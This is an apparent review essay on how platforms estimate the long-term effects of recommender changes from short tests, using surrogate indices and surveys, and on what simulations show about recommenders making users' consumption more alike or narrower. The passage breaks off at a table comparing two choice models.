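*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports on a daylong workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Many of the paper's authors work at companies such as Pinterest, Netflix and Meta. According to the paper, platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and the paper cites a 2019 study of 13 organizations in which most tests ran for two weeks or less. At least seven platforms also run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

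The participants agreed that platforms can't wait for long-term outcomes in ordinary tests. Even a test that lasts long enough to observe retention may be too small to detect an effect. Chou (2026) points out in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that most changes to a subscription service, including changes to its recommendations, affect retention so little that only very large experiments can measure the difference. Companies therefore estimate the long-term effect from short-term behaviour.

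### Surrogates

A surrogate is a short-term measurement that stands in for a long-term one. A surrogate index combines several of them into a prediction of the long-term outcome. Suppose an app finds from past users that the expected number of active days in a user's sixth month is

3 + 2.5*a* + 0.05*c*,

where *a* is the number of days the user was active in the first week and *c* is the number of clicks in that week. A new ranker raises *a* by 0.02 and *c* by 1. The index then predicts 2.5 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.10 extra active days in the sixth month.

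A simpler method, the autosurrogate, uses the short-run effect on the long-run metric itself, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Here, 0.02 extra active days per week comes to about 0.09 per month. Sigerson and colleagues report that this method is often hard to beat with more elaborate indices.

A surrogate index gives the right answer only if the short-term measurements carry the whole effect of the change. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, writes the condition as

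E[*Y* | *T*, *S*, *X*] = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

where *Y* is the long-term outcome, *T* is the user's test group, *S* is the surrogate and *X* is what the platform knew about the user beforehand. In the example, two otherwise similar users with the same clicks and active days in their first week must have the same expected activity in month six, whichever ranker they had. Misleading headlines would violate this. If they win the extra clicks but cost 0.2 active days in month six as users lose trust, the true effect is −0.10 and the index still predicts +0.10. The autosurrogate is wrong too, because nobody has stayed away yet.

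The index can also fail when the whole effect passes through the surrogate. In an example from Chen, *S* = *T* + *U* and *Y* = *S* + *U*, where *U* is a hidden trait. Suppose *T* is 1 for a new ranker and 0 for the old one, *S* is early activity, *Y* is later activity, and *U* is free time, which makes people more active both early and later. Among users with the same ranker, each extra unit of early activity goes with two extra units of later activity, so an index built from those users predicts that the new ranker will have an effect of 2. The true effect is 1. At the music service Pandora, a 21-month advertising experiment showed that methods based on ordinary user data often misestimated long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong.

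Learning the weights from past experiments is safer, but chance differences between test groups can distort the results. If the users in one group happen to be slightly more active, both its short-term and long-term metrics will be high. Across many tests, this makes the two effects look related even if none of the tested changes did anything. Analysts can avoid this by measuring the short-term effect on half of each test's users and the long-term effect on the other half. They still need at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few platforms have that many.

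### How often the sign changes

Most workshop participants did not consider it a common problem for a change to help in the short run but hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft team that could not find any experiment where a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

The most detailed figures come from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 test groups in experiments on personalization algorithms. They compared the measured effect on a daily outcome, averaged over 63 days, with the effect estimated using an autosurrogate, which predicted this average from the first 14 days. If Netflix had launched every variant with a significant positive effect, the two methods would have led to the same decision about 95% of the time.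 None of the variants favoured by the 14-day prediction was significantly harmful over the full period.

The 95% agreement partly reflects how few variants qualified for launch by either method. The two-week method found 65% of the variants that qualified on the 63-day results, and 79% of the variants it selected qualified on those results. Combined with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that about 96 in every 1,000 variants qualified on the 63-day results. The two-week method would have launched 62 of those, missed 34 and launched 17 others. Never launching anything would have matched the 63-day results about 90% of the time. The two methods also share their first 14 days of data, and neither covers anything after day 63.

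Zhang and colleagues still favour the shorter tests. They estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests than longer ones to achieve the same total gain, but could run up to four times as many.

An effect can keep the same sign while its size changes greatly. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users can take about a month to reach half of its long-term level. If the effect approaches that level along a simple exponential curve, only about 15% of it is visible on day 7, so an autosurrogate measured that day would need a conversion factor of nearly 7. Other effects shrink over time. When Pinterest tested badges, which tell users that something new is waiting, the gain in daily active users fell from 7% to 2.5%, which corresponds to a conversion factor of about a third.

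Selection also biases the evidence on reversals in both directions. Participants thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are, because they make interesting stories. But teams usually stop tests with very large effects early, and companies reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little systematic public evidence.

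### Four reversals

The workshop participants named some areas where reversals are more likely, including changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive monetization in games, and certain pricing tests. Content quality is also where a click predictor is most likely to go wrong, so reversals could be rare among all tests and still be common among the changes that matter most for a myopic recommender. The best-known cases are these:

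| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group | After a month, activity was up on most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions | After two years, activity was lower |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in the holdout |
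| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their queries | Users came back less often |

Little public information is available about these cases. For the first, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* takes the one-month result from an internal Facebook document of 2019 and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. It does not give the size of the later decline. Removing the terms that demoted clickbait and pages full of ads had the largest effect. Facebook's ranking may also have changed substantially over the two years, so the decline could partly reflect those later changes. On its transparency site, Meta describes a different kind of integrity holdout, in which it exempts a small sample of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement.

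The notification result comes from Meta's own analytics team, and the Bing result from a 2013 paper by Song, Shi and Fu. Sigerson and colleagues cite both. The report of an early dip at YouTube comes from Cristos Goodrow, who led work on its recommendations and is quoted in a 2017 book by John Doerr. YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's Recommendation System* also reports that demoting such videos raised watch time, by 0.5% over two and a half months, but it doesn't mention a dip, so only Goodrow's account supports a reversal.

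None of these experiments establishes that anyone's tastes changed. The Bing researchers attribute their result to users gradually losing confidence in the search engine. Facebook's users may likewise have learned that its headlines were misleading, or got tired of the feed, while wanting the same things as before.

Retraining also complicates long experiments on feeds. Sigerson and colleagues note that an algorithm that keeps learning from its data changes during a test even if no engineer modifies it. After a year, the two systems differ in their histories as well as in what the researchers originally varied.

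### What a longer horizon rewards

Facebook's holdout results favoured ending the demotion of clickbait when judged over one month, but favoured keeping the demotion when judged over two years. A launch rule based on long-term retention can therefore correct a short-sighted ranker that wins clicks by disappointing people.

The same rule also gives more credit to changes that keep users for less welcome reasons. A new habit, a new taste or a growing dependence on the app may take months to affect how often someone returns, so a longer test selects more strongly for changes that produce them. A surrogate can have the same effect without a long test. If past experiments show that users who open more notifications become more regular visitors, an index learned from those experiments will favour rankers that get people to open notifications, even if users return out of a habit they would rather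 not have.

Two rankers could each raise the share of users who return on a given day from 60% to 61%, one with better recommendations and the other with a series of cliffhangers that people watch late at night and regret. A launch decision based on retention would be the same for both. Platforms that have kept some users on mostly chronological feeds report that those users spend less time on the platform and return less often, and that the gap lasts for months or years. This is strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back, but it does not show whether they return out of satisfaction or dependence.

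### Asking users

Some platforms use surveys to tell the two apart. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts watch time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gave the video four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts everyone else's ratings, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers it kept out of training. Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that the company had introduced two new internal metrics within two years but was still working out what counted as quality.

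Surveys have an advantage over clicks and controls such as "see less like this" because a platform can survey a random sample of users, whereas a small minority accounts for most clicks and most use of the controls. At the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, five of seven platforms said they were already using predicted answers to survey questions about single items. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The predictions are rough, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation.

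Platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who sees it. Some come from paid raters, and others from the mix of people who engage with the item. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments that appealed to a politically diverse audience tended to be of higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

Survey questions about the platform as a whole are hard to use as launch metrics because few ranking changes move the answers enough to detect. Facebook's 2018 switch to ranking for "meaningful social interactions" was a major change, but it raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. An internal document described such measures as often too noisy for everyday product decisions. Questions about single items are more sensitive, and several platforms said that predicted answers to at least one such question correlated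 with long-term retention. There is no clear public evidence that using these predictions in ranking improves retention.

The choice of survey question also matters. Most items qualify as "worth your time," and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation.

Even a well-worded survey measures only what people think now. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users would have given the long-horizon recommender excellent scores in a satisfaction survey, even though it had shifted their preferences. To detect such a shift, researchers need to compare users with people whom the recommender did not influence in the same way, for example in a randomized experiment that measures attitudes directly.

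### When teams optimize the surrogate

A surrogate that predicted long-term outcomes well in past experiments can stop predicting them once teams try to raise it. One workshop participant gave an example of such "metric gaming". Suppose that in past tests, changes that raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team that knows this could send every user a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would go up, but activity on day 60 might not, because the earlier changes raised both by making the product better.

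Launch rules can cause the same problem even when nobody games the metric, because they can favour variants that raise the surrogate but not retention. Sigerson and colleagues report that a surrogate usually works only for experiments similar to those it was learned from, and can go out of date as the experiments change. The only way to check whether a surrogate still works is to keep running some long experiments.

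Chen studied how surrogates fail without gaming, when part of an effect bypasses the surrogate. One test used data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers and hid some of the final outcomes. The index's estimate had a bias of 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7.2% of the time. A diagnostic check flagged a problem in just 11% of trials. The check did detect the problem in an experiment with 14 million users. In simulations, however, it still missed some violations that made the confidence intervals wrong, even with larger samples. Larger samples made smaller violations detectable, but they also narrowed the intervals, so even smaller violations could make them wrong.

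Chen recommends a more cautious method for tests in which the earliest users have already reached the long-term outcome. It starts from the measured effect on those users and adds

*λ* × (predicted effect on all users − predicted effect on the early users),

where *λ* sets how much to rely on the predictions. If the prediction model is biased, the bias largely cancels in the difference. The method needs the early users to be representative, and it fails if the effect drifts while people are still joining the test. A feed that retrains during that time could cause such drift, because later users would meet a different model.

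Some tests measure retention, but imprecisely. For these, Chou proposes a weighted average of the effect on a surrogate and the effect on retention. Retention should get more weight in larger tests, which measure it more precisely, and less when the surrogate is a better guide to it. With the settings of Chou's main simulation, the formula gives retention a weight of 7% when each group has 1,000 users and 89% when each has 20,000. These weights apply to the raw effects, and effects on the surrogate were typically ten times as large as those on retention, so the surrogate still had considerable influence in the larger tests. In the simulations, using the weighted average could produce much larger gains than using either measure alone.

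Other work examines surrogates that companies already use. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable a surrogate is and looks for groups of users for whom it fails. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix compared launch rules on 123 past tests before adopting a new surrogate. By the time of the paper, Netflix had computed that surrogate for 257 tests. Such a comparison can show which rule would have picked better variants in past tests, but the teams that designed those variants were not yet trying to raise the new metric.

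## Simulations of users becoming more alike

Company-wide figures such as watch time and retention don't show whether a platform's users are starting to consume the same things. Finding out from real data would take years of individual histories and a comparison group that the recommender never influenced, so much of the research uses simulations. These test for homogenization, in which users' consumption becomes more alike, and narrowing, in which one user's consumption concentrates on fewer items or topics.

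### Measuring overlap and concentration

A common measure of homogenization is the Jaccard index, the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number at least one has consumed. If one person has played artists A, B, C and D and another has played C, D, E and F, they share two of six artists, and the index is 0.33.

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly a total is divided. For *d* items with counts *w*₁ to *w*_d and an average count of *w̄*, it is

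*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ| / (2*d*²*w̄*).

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all items are consumed equally often and close to 1 if one of many items accounts for nearly all consumption. Researchers calculate it for one user's consumption to check whether that user's range of items is narrowing, and for the whole catalogue to measure how much demand concentrates on a few hits.

Suppose a music service has four artists, A, B, C and D, and two listeners, Ann and Ben, who each play eight songs a week. At first, Ann plays A seven times and B once, while Ben plays D seven times and C once. Then the service starts recommending A and B to everyone, and each listener plays A four times and B four times.

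| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gini within each listener's plays | 0.375 | 0 |
| Gini across the catalogue | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Jaccard overlap between Ann and Ben | 0 | 1 |

Each listener's plays are now more evenly spread, but the two listeners' plays are identical and half of the catalogue goes unplayed. The reverse change would make each listener's plays narrower and the two listeners less alike.

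Studies of "filter bubbles" often confuse changes within one user with differences between users. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) compared four simulations and found that some measured changes within one user over time, while others measured overlap between users or differences between groups. One of the four, by Aridor, Goncalves and Sikdar, measured both changes within users and overlap between them. In that simulation, recommendations kept each user's choices from narrowing but made users more alike.

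### One training run or many

The best-known simulation of homogenization is by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. It has 100 users with fixed tastes. The utility that a user gets from an item is

*V* = *P* + *Q*,

where *P* is the part that the user can judge in advance and *Q* is the part that they can't. On average, *P* makes up 98% of the total, so these users know nearly everything about how much they will like an item.

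The recommender influences simulated users mainly through the order of its list. In each round, every user consumes the item with the highest value of *n*^(−0.8) × *P*, where *n* is the item's position and *P* is its known utility. If the top item has a known utility of 0.5, an item with a known utility of 0.9 beats it from second place (0.52 against 0.50) but loses from third place (0.37). Ten new items arrive in every round, and nobody consumes the same item twice.

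Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders. The first ranks items by popularity, the second by how well their tags match the user's profile (content filtering), and the third by what the user's social connections have consumed (social filtering). The fourth uses matrix factorization, the fifth ranks items at random, and the sixth, the "ideal" recommender, ranks them by the user's true utility. The ideal recommender is the baseline because people with similar tastes will consume some of the same items even if everyone gets what suits them best. To measure homogenization, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar and compared the pair's Jaccard index with its value under ideal recommendations.

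In one version of the experiment, users chose among randomly ordered new items for 50 rounds. The system then trained once and made recommendations for another 50 rounds. In the other version, the system began recommending after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. With a single training run, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, overlap rose above the ideal level under every recommender except the random one, and it kept rising without a corresponding gain in utility. Overlap between randomly paired users was also above the ideal level, most of all under the popularity recommender and least under content filtering.

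Losses varied between users, and those who got less utility than they would have from ideal recommendations generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a system with a simplified model of users' tastes pushes people with unusual preferences towards choices that suit others. That is plausible, but the pattern is a correlation between simulated users, and a system that misjudges someone could cause both the overlap and the loss.

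Lucherini, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, repeated the experiment with a software package they had built for such simulations. They ran 400 trials of each recommender instead of ten, and again found much more homogenization with repeated training than with a single training run. However, they worked only from the published description, which was ambiguous about details such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first round. They tried many versions and chose the one that came closest to the original results, so the replication is weaker confirmation than an independent test would be. Winecoff and colleagues found that the result also depends on how the researchers pair users.

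The two training schedules also differ in the length of the start-up period, which affects the Jaccard index because it counts everything users have consumed since the first round. By the end, half of each user's history predates the first recommendation with a single training run, compared with a tenth with repeated training. If two users had no items in common from the start-up period but made identical choices afterwards, their index would be 50/150, or 0.33, with a single training run and 90/110, or 0.82, with repeated training, although the recommender made them equally alike in both cases. A system that trains only once also can't recommend anything that arrived after the start-up period.

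A cleaner test would retrain a second system just as often, but on choices that users made under random recommendations. Neither team reports such a test. Chaney and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the biased log contributes to homogenization. In a preliminary test, they found that weighting the data both reduced homogenization and raised utility.

Lucherini and colleagues also added creators who make more of whatever users have just consumed. Each creator's output became narrower over time under every recommender, including the random one. The Jaccard index can miss homogenization here. If two creators drift towards the same style, their separate audiences consume increasingly similar items, but the index stays at zero because the audiences have no items in common. The researchers therefore used the distance between users' average items instead. They report that this distance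 increased by more than was needed to serve users well, and conclude that users became more alike. But a larger distance would mean users became less alike, so either the description of the measure or the conclusion must be wrong.

### Simulated shoppers and listeners

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from purchase histories that Amazon customers volunteered for research. After six months of real purchases, the next 24 months are simulated. Each simulated customer buys as many items on a given day as the real one did, but the simulation determines which items. The customer picks from the recommender's top 20 items with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender is retrained every month. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), by largely the same team,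 repeats the experiment with a partly different set of algorithms and adds listening histories from the music site Last.fm. Both papers vary the adoption rate from 0, where customers never follow the recommendations, to 1, where they always do.

In the 2025 simulation, higher adoption made individual customers' purchases more even. After 24 months, the average individual Gini was about 11% lower with full adoption than with no adoption for one algorithm (LightGCN) and 35% lower for another (NeuMF). Light buyers hardly changed. But most of the algorithms concentrated total demand on fewer products. Researchers call this combination of rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity the diversity paradox.

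The effect on overlap between customers depended on the algorithm. Full adoption raised the average Jaccard index by 110% with LightGCN but lowered it by 33% with NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm in the test. In the 2026 simulation of Amazon, overlap more than doubled with three of the eight algorithms. One of these, SpectralCF, also raised the catalogue's Gini from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, no algorithm raised overlap by more than about 15%, and one slightly lowered it.

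Part of the gap between the two sites may come from how each dataset defines an item. The Last.fm data contain 366 listeners and 9,254 artists, so their histories rarely overlap much. The items in the 2025 Amazon simulation are 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins, and the 1,448 items in the 2026 version appear to be categories too. Two customers who both buy coffee therefore count as more alike even if they never buy the same brand.

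In the 2026 study, the three algorithms that later more than doubled the overlap between customers were already recommending a small share of the Amazon catalogue before the loop began. In the initial accuracy tests, SpectralCF's recommendations covered 1.7% of the catalogue, DCN-V2's covered 4.1% and BPR's covered 7.5%, while the other five algorithms covered between 39% and 71%. Similarly, LightGCN in the 2025 study recommended only the 20 most popular categories at full adoption.

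An algorithm that recommends the same few items to everyone will make customers more alike even if it never retrains. Barlacchi and colleagues vary how often customers follow the recommendations, but every recommender in their simulations retrains monthly. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of retraining from the effect of having a recommender at all. They plan to study how often the recommender retrains.

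### Narrowing without a recommender

The 2026 study also tracked each simulation month by month. On both sites, the average individual Gini rose steadily over the 24 months at every adoption rate. It started lower when adoption was higher, but then rose in a similar way. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop gradually narrows people's consumption however closely they follow the recommendations.

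The study includes runs with an adoption rate of zero, in which no simulated purchase comes from the recommender's list. If individual diversity fell at every rate, as the paper reports, the recommender can't have caused the fall in those runs. The curves have similar shapes at the other rates, so the recommender may not have caused much of the fall there either.

One is the rule for independent choices. A customer who ignores the recommendations chooses from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the customer's own most frequent purchases and 20% are new to them. The chance of picking an item rises with its total past sales *s* through the term

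*G* log(1 + *s*),

where *G* is the customer's own Gini coefficient. The rule also includes random noise, a bonus for rare items and a setting for how much the customer explores. Leaving aside the first two and setting the third to 1, a customer with a Gini of 0.3 is about four times as likely to pick an item with 1,000 past sales as one with ten. For a customer with a Gini of 0.6, the ratio is about 15. Customers whose purchases become more uneven are therefore drawn more strongly to popular items, which can make their purchases more uneven still. This is a feedback loop in its own right, and it needs no recommender.

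The other explanation is that the measure covers a customer's whole history instead of the latest month, so it can rise even when habits stay the same. Suppose someone always has a 50% chance of buying coffee and a 5% chance of buying each of ten other products. After two purchases, their Gini is 0, whether they bought one product twice or two products once each. As purchases accumulate, it approaches 0.41. The simulated customers start with several months of real purchases, which should weaken this effect.

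The individual Gini also ignores products a customer has never bought. Someone who has bought two products five times each has a Gini of 0, and trying a third product once raises it to 0.24, so exploration can look like narrowing. The measure can also make narrowing look like exploration, because a customer who divides their purchases evenly among 20 products has the same Gini as one who divides them evenly among 500. This may be how LightGCN lowered the individual Gini while offering customers only 20 categories.

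The runs with zero adoption serve as a control group, so comparing runs with different adoption rates at the end of the simulation gives better evidence about the recommender than comparing the start and end of a single run. By that comparison, following recommendations made consumption more even for listeners on Last.fm and had a weaker, less consistent effect on Amazon. The researchers could test whether the recommender's own effect changes over time by measuring each month's consumption separately and subtracting the results at zero adoption.

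Overlap between customers needs the same correction. If two people each buy from 50 of the 1,448 Amazon categories at random, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.02. After each has bought from 500 categories, it is about 0.21, because longer histories share more categories by chance. Overlap would therefore rise somewhat over time in any simulation of this kind. But on Amazon, overlap was also higher at higher adoption rates, and longer histories can't explain that difference because customers make the same number of purchases at every rate. On Last.fm, the average overlap across all the algorithms was slightly lower at higher adoption rates.

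### Separating filter bubbles from homogenization

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, measure both kinds of change on one scale. Each item in their simulation has a quality *q* and a genre *g*, which is a point on a line. Each user has a fixed favourite point *p*, and gets a utility of

*q* − |*p* − *g*|

from an item. Most users and items lie near the middle of the line. Users have only a rough idea of an item's quality and genre, so they combine their own impression with whatever information the recommender supplies.

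The researchers define *inter-user diversity* as the variance of users' average genres, and *intra-user diversity* as the average variance within one user's consumption. The filter bubble effect is the first divided by the second. Suppose one user consumes items with genres −4 and −2, and another consumes items with genres 2 and 4. Their averages are −3 and 3, so inter-user diversity is 9, intra-user diversity is 1 and the filter bubble effect is 9. If popular recommendations move both users two points towards the middle, the first consumes items at −2 and 0, and the second consumes items at 0 and 2. Inter-user diversity and the filter bubble effect both fall to 1, but intra-user diversity stays at 1 because neither user consumes a wider range than before.

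In one simulation, 1,000 users each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds, with five new items arriving each round. Three of the recommenders used past consumption to show users how often others had consumed an item, to give more weight to similar users, or to do both. Compared with no recommendations, all three greatly reduced diversity between users but barely changed the diversity of what each user consumed. Most users were near the middle, so popular items tended to be there too, and their popularity then attracted everyone else.

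Average intra-user diversity stayed stable because users with unusual tastes consumed a wider range of items, adding popular ones to their usual choices, while users with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range.

Better information about items had a different effect. Users who saw every item's true genre, with or without its true quality, stayed closer to their own tastes, so each consumed a narrower range of items and they became less alike. Users who saw only the true quality tried good items far from their usual genre, so their individual ranges widened and their averages moved closer together. A recommender can therefore narrow or widen what people consume, depending on what it helps them learn about items, even if their tastes never change.

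Anwar and colleagues also designed two alternatives. One shows how popular an item is compared with others of the same genre, which removes the advantage of mainstream genres. It widened individual ranges and brought users' averages closer together. The other promotes good items from unusual genres. It widened individual ranges on average, but increased the differences between users by a larger proportion. This strengthened the filter bubble effect, which the researchers define as the ratio of differences between users to individual range. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its two parts, and the researchers don't recommend either minimizing or maximizing it.

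### Which simulated users can change their tastes

In most of these simulations, users become more alike even though their tastes don't change. Chaney and colleagues fix each user's utility for each item, and note that recommenders may not change underlying preferences, especially over short periods. The T-RECS replication also keeps tastes fixed, although the software can model changing ones. In its extension, creators adapt but users' tastes stay the same. Anwar's and Mansoury's simulations also use fixed tastes. In the work by Aridor and colleagues, consuming one item changes what users believe about other items, which can change their choices without changing their tastes.

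The simulated customers of Barlacchi and colleagues are harder to classify because the model has no separate variable for their tastes. Their independent choices depend partly on their past purchases, including those from the recommender's list, so a customer who buys vitamins on a recommendation may keep buying them independently. That would count as a preference shift if it lasted, but the researchers built this habit into the choice rule, so the simulation isn't evidence that real customers form it.

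Users' tastes can change directly in the models of Jiang, Kalimeris, and Dean and Morgenstern. Only Dean and Morgenstern's model shows tastes becoming the same, which happens when users who start near the same item undergo mode collapse.

Some newer studies simulate users with language models instead of formulas. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on past experience. It uses these users to compare traditional recommenders with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item instead of scoring a list of candidates. Such users could change their choices in ways no researcher specified, which would make it harder to tell whether a change reflects how people respond to recommendations or only how the language model simulates their responses.

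## How assumptions about users drive simulation results

Suppose a greedy recommender chooses between topic A, in which a reader's interest is 0.50, and topic B, in which it is 0.45. It measures both interests exactly and always shows the topic with the higher one. If showing a topic leaves interest unchanged, the system shows A forever. If each showing adds 0.02 to the reader's interest in that topic, interest in A reaches 0.70 after ten showings and B never appears. If each showing subtracts 0.02, interest in A drops to 0.44 after three showings and the system switches to B. It then alternates between the two, and after ten showings in total both interests are below 0.40. The algorithm and the starting interests are the same in all three cases, so the different results come from the assumption about how each showing affects the reader's interest.

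Any test of a recommender relies on assumptions about users. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that even a standard test on fixed data implicitly simulates a simple user. One advantage of an explicit simulation is that readers can see its assumptions.

### Whether tastes move, and in which direction

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, build their simulated users from three effects that psychologists have studied. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. Under operant conditioning, they turn towards things that were better than expected and away from things that were worse. Under hedonic adaptation, their feelings return to a baseline. If *π* is the user's taste, *v* the recommended item and *b* the baseline, the new taste is

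*π* + *γ*(*v* − *π*) under mere exposure,

*π* + *γ*|*s*|(sgn(*s*)*v* − *π*) under operant conditioning, and

*π* + *γ*(*b* − *π*) under hedonic adaptation.

The surprise *s* is positive if the user rates the item above a weighted average of their past ratings. (The paper's formula for *s* has the opposite sign, which contradicts its own description.)

Suppose a reader's taste for sport is −0.5, sport is at 1, and *γ* is 0.1. Under mere exposure, each sports story closes a tenth of the gap, so after four stories the reader likes sport slightly. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the same reader would come to dislike sport more with every story. If the reader under mere exposure also adapts towards a baseline of −0.5 at a rate of 0.01, their taste settles at 0.86 instead of 1. When the sports stories stop, the distance to the baseline halves about every 69 steps, so whether a researcher finds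 a lasting preference shift depends on when they measure it.

Operant conditioning makes the simulated users bored. A greedy recommender finds an item the user likes, and the user's taste for it grows as long as it beats expectations. Once expectations catch up, a small disappointment can start a downward spiral that ends with the user liking almost nothing, until another item happens to surprise them. Curmei and colleagues know of no such oscillation in the psychological literature and suggest it may be a weakness of their formula.

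The experiments cited for these assumptions don't settle whether repeated exposure makes people like something more or less. In one, each additional showing of a product image raised people's ratings of the product's shape by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, three 15-second viewings of a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. Both effects could occur in a feed, but neither experiment resembles months of personalized recommendations.

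Curmei and colleagues also criticize the reinforcement model of Jiang and colleagues for predicting that interest can grow without limit. In their own models, no sequence of recommendations can push tastes beyond a fixed bound. The bound makes the predictions more plausible, but it follows from the formulas, and the researchers did not test the models on platform data.

Simulations of a recommender with "momentum" show how much the choice of user model can matter. This recommender shows only items that lie in the direction in which its estimate of the user's taste last moved, so it keeps pushing the user further that way. When tastes were fixed, it did worse than an ordinary recommender that picks items at random but favours high-scoring ones, but it achieved higher engagement and more varied consumption when mere exposure to items moved tastes towards them. Those gains came from shifting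 users' tastes, as the recommender was designed to do, yet a dashboard of engagement and diversity would record an improvement on both measures.

### What users know without recommendations

Users can also narrow their choices because they are unsure what they will like. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, give each user a fixed value for each item,

*x* = *v*ᵢ + *βv*,

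where *v*ᵢ is personal to the user and *v* is common to everyone. Users learn an item's value only by consuming it, and they assume that similar items have similar values. They choose the item with the highest

*μ* − *aσ*²/2,

where *μ* is the value they expect, *σ*² is their uncertainty about it and *a* is their aversion to risk.

In the paper's small example, four items form a ring. A user expects a value of 0 from each, with a variance of 1, then tries one that is worth −0.5. The user now expects −0.25 from the two neighbouring items and −0.125 from the opposite one. A user who ignores risk picks the opposite item. But the user is more certain about the neighbours, whose variance has dropped to 0.75, compared with 0.94 for the opposite item. If the user's risk aversion, *a*, is above 4/3, this certainty leads them to pick a neighbour, even though it is similar to the item they disliked.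 If the first item had been worth 0.5, every user would have picked a neighbour.

In the full simulation, users made 20 choices from 200 items. Without recommendations, users' consecutive choices tended to get closer together over time. A recommender that told users the part of each item's value that all users share weakened this narrowing, but it also increased overlap between users by steering them all towards the same good items. Both effects depend on the assumptions. When the values of similar items were unrelated, the recommender had no effect on how far users moved between choices. In runs without recommendations or risk aversion, users with less varied choices were better off on average, because users who found something good stayed near it while disappointed users moved away.

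The recommender in this model is given the common values at the start and never retrains. Aridor and colleagues therefore show how information can affect people's choices, but not the effects of a retraining loop.

In *Simulating the Impact of Recommender Systems*, Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci (2020) limit what users know in a different way. Each user can choose only from an awareness set of popular items and items that suit them. An item's utility is normally the user's predicted rating, but the recommender adds ten items to the set and doubles their utility. The user then picks an item with probability proportional to *e*^(*utility*). The researchers chose to double the utility because this led users to pick a recommended item 60–70% of the time.

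How often users follow recommendations also depends on how many other items they know about. Suppose a user would rate every item 4. If the simulation doubles this to 8 for recommended items, the user is *e*⁴, or about 55, times as likely to pick a given recommended item as one that isn't recommended. Ten recommendations then account for about 52% of choices if the user knows 500 other items, but only about 1% if the user knows 50,000. The researchers tested numbers of known items between these two on Kindle book ratings, and found that recommendations had more influence on users who knew about fewer items. Barlacchi and colleagues instead set the adoption rate directly, so it doesn't depend on how many items users know about.

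### How users pick from a list

Mansoury's simulated users choose by rank alone, and Chaney's weigh rank against what they know about the item. Neither study fitted its rule to the choices people made from lists they were shown. *From Ranked Lists to Carousels* (2022) says that comparisons of recommender designs very rarely use click models, which describe how people scan a page and decide what to click.

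Hazrati and Ricci (2022), in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, fitted two choice rules to the logs of a shop for health and sports products. The logs record 250,000 occasions on which one of 935 users saw 12 recommended items. The first rule, a multinomial logit, gives each item a utility *u* based on features such as its price, popularity and rank, and draws the user's choice at random with probability

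*e*^*u* / (1 + the sum of *e*^*u* over all 12 items).

The 1 stands for clicking on nothing. The second rule uses CatBoost, a machine-learning method based on decision trees, and always selects the item with the highest predicted probability of a click. The researchers fitted both rules to early data and simulated the next five months, refitting each rule monthly on its own simulated choices.

| | Multinomial logit | CatBoost |
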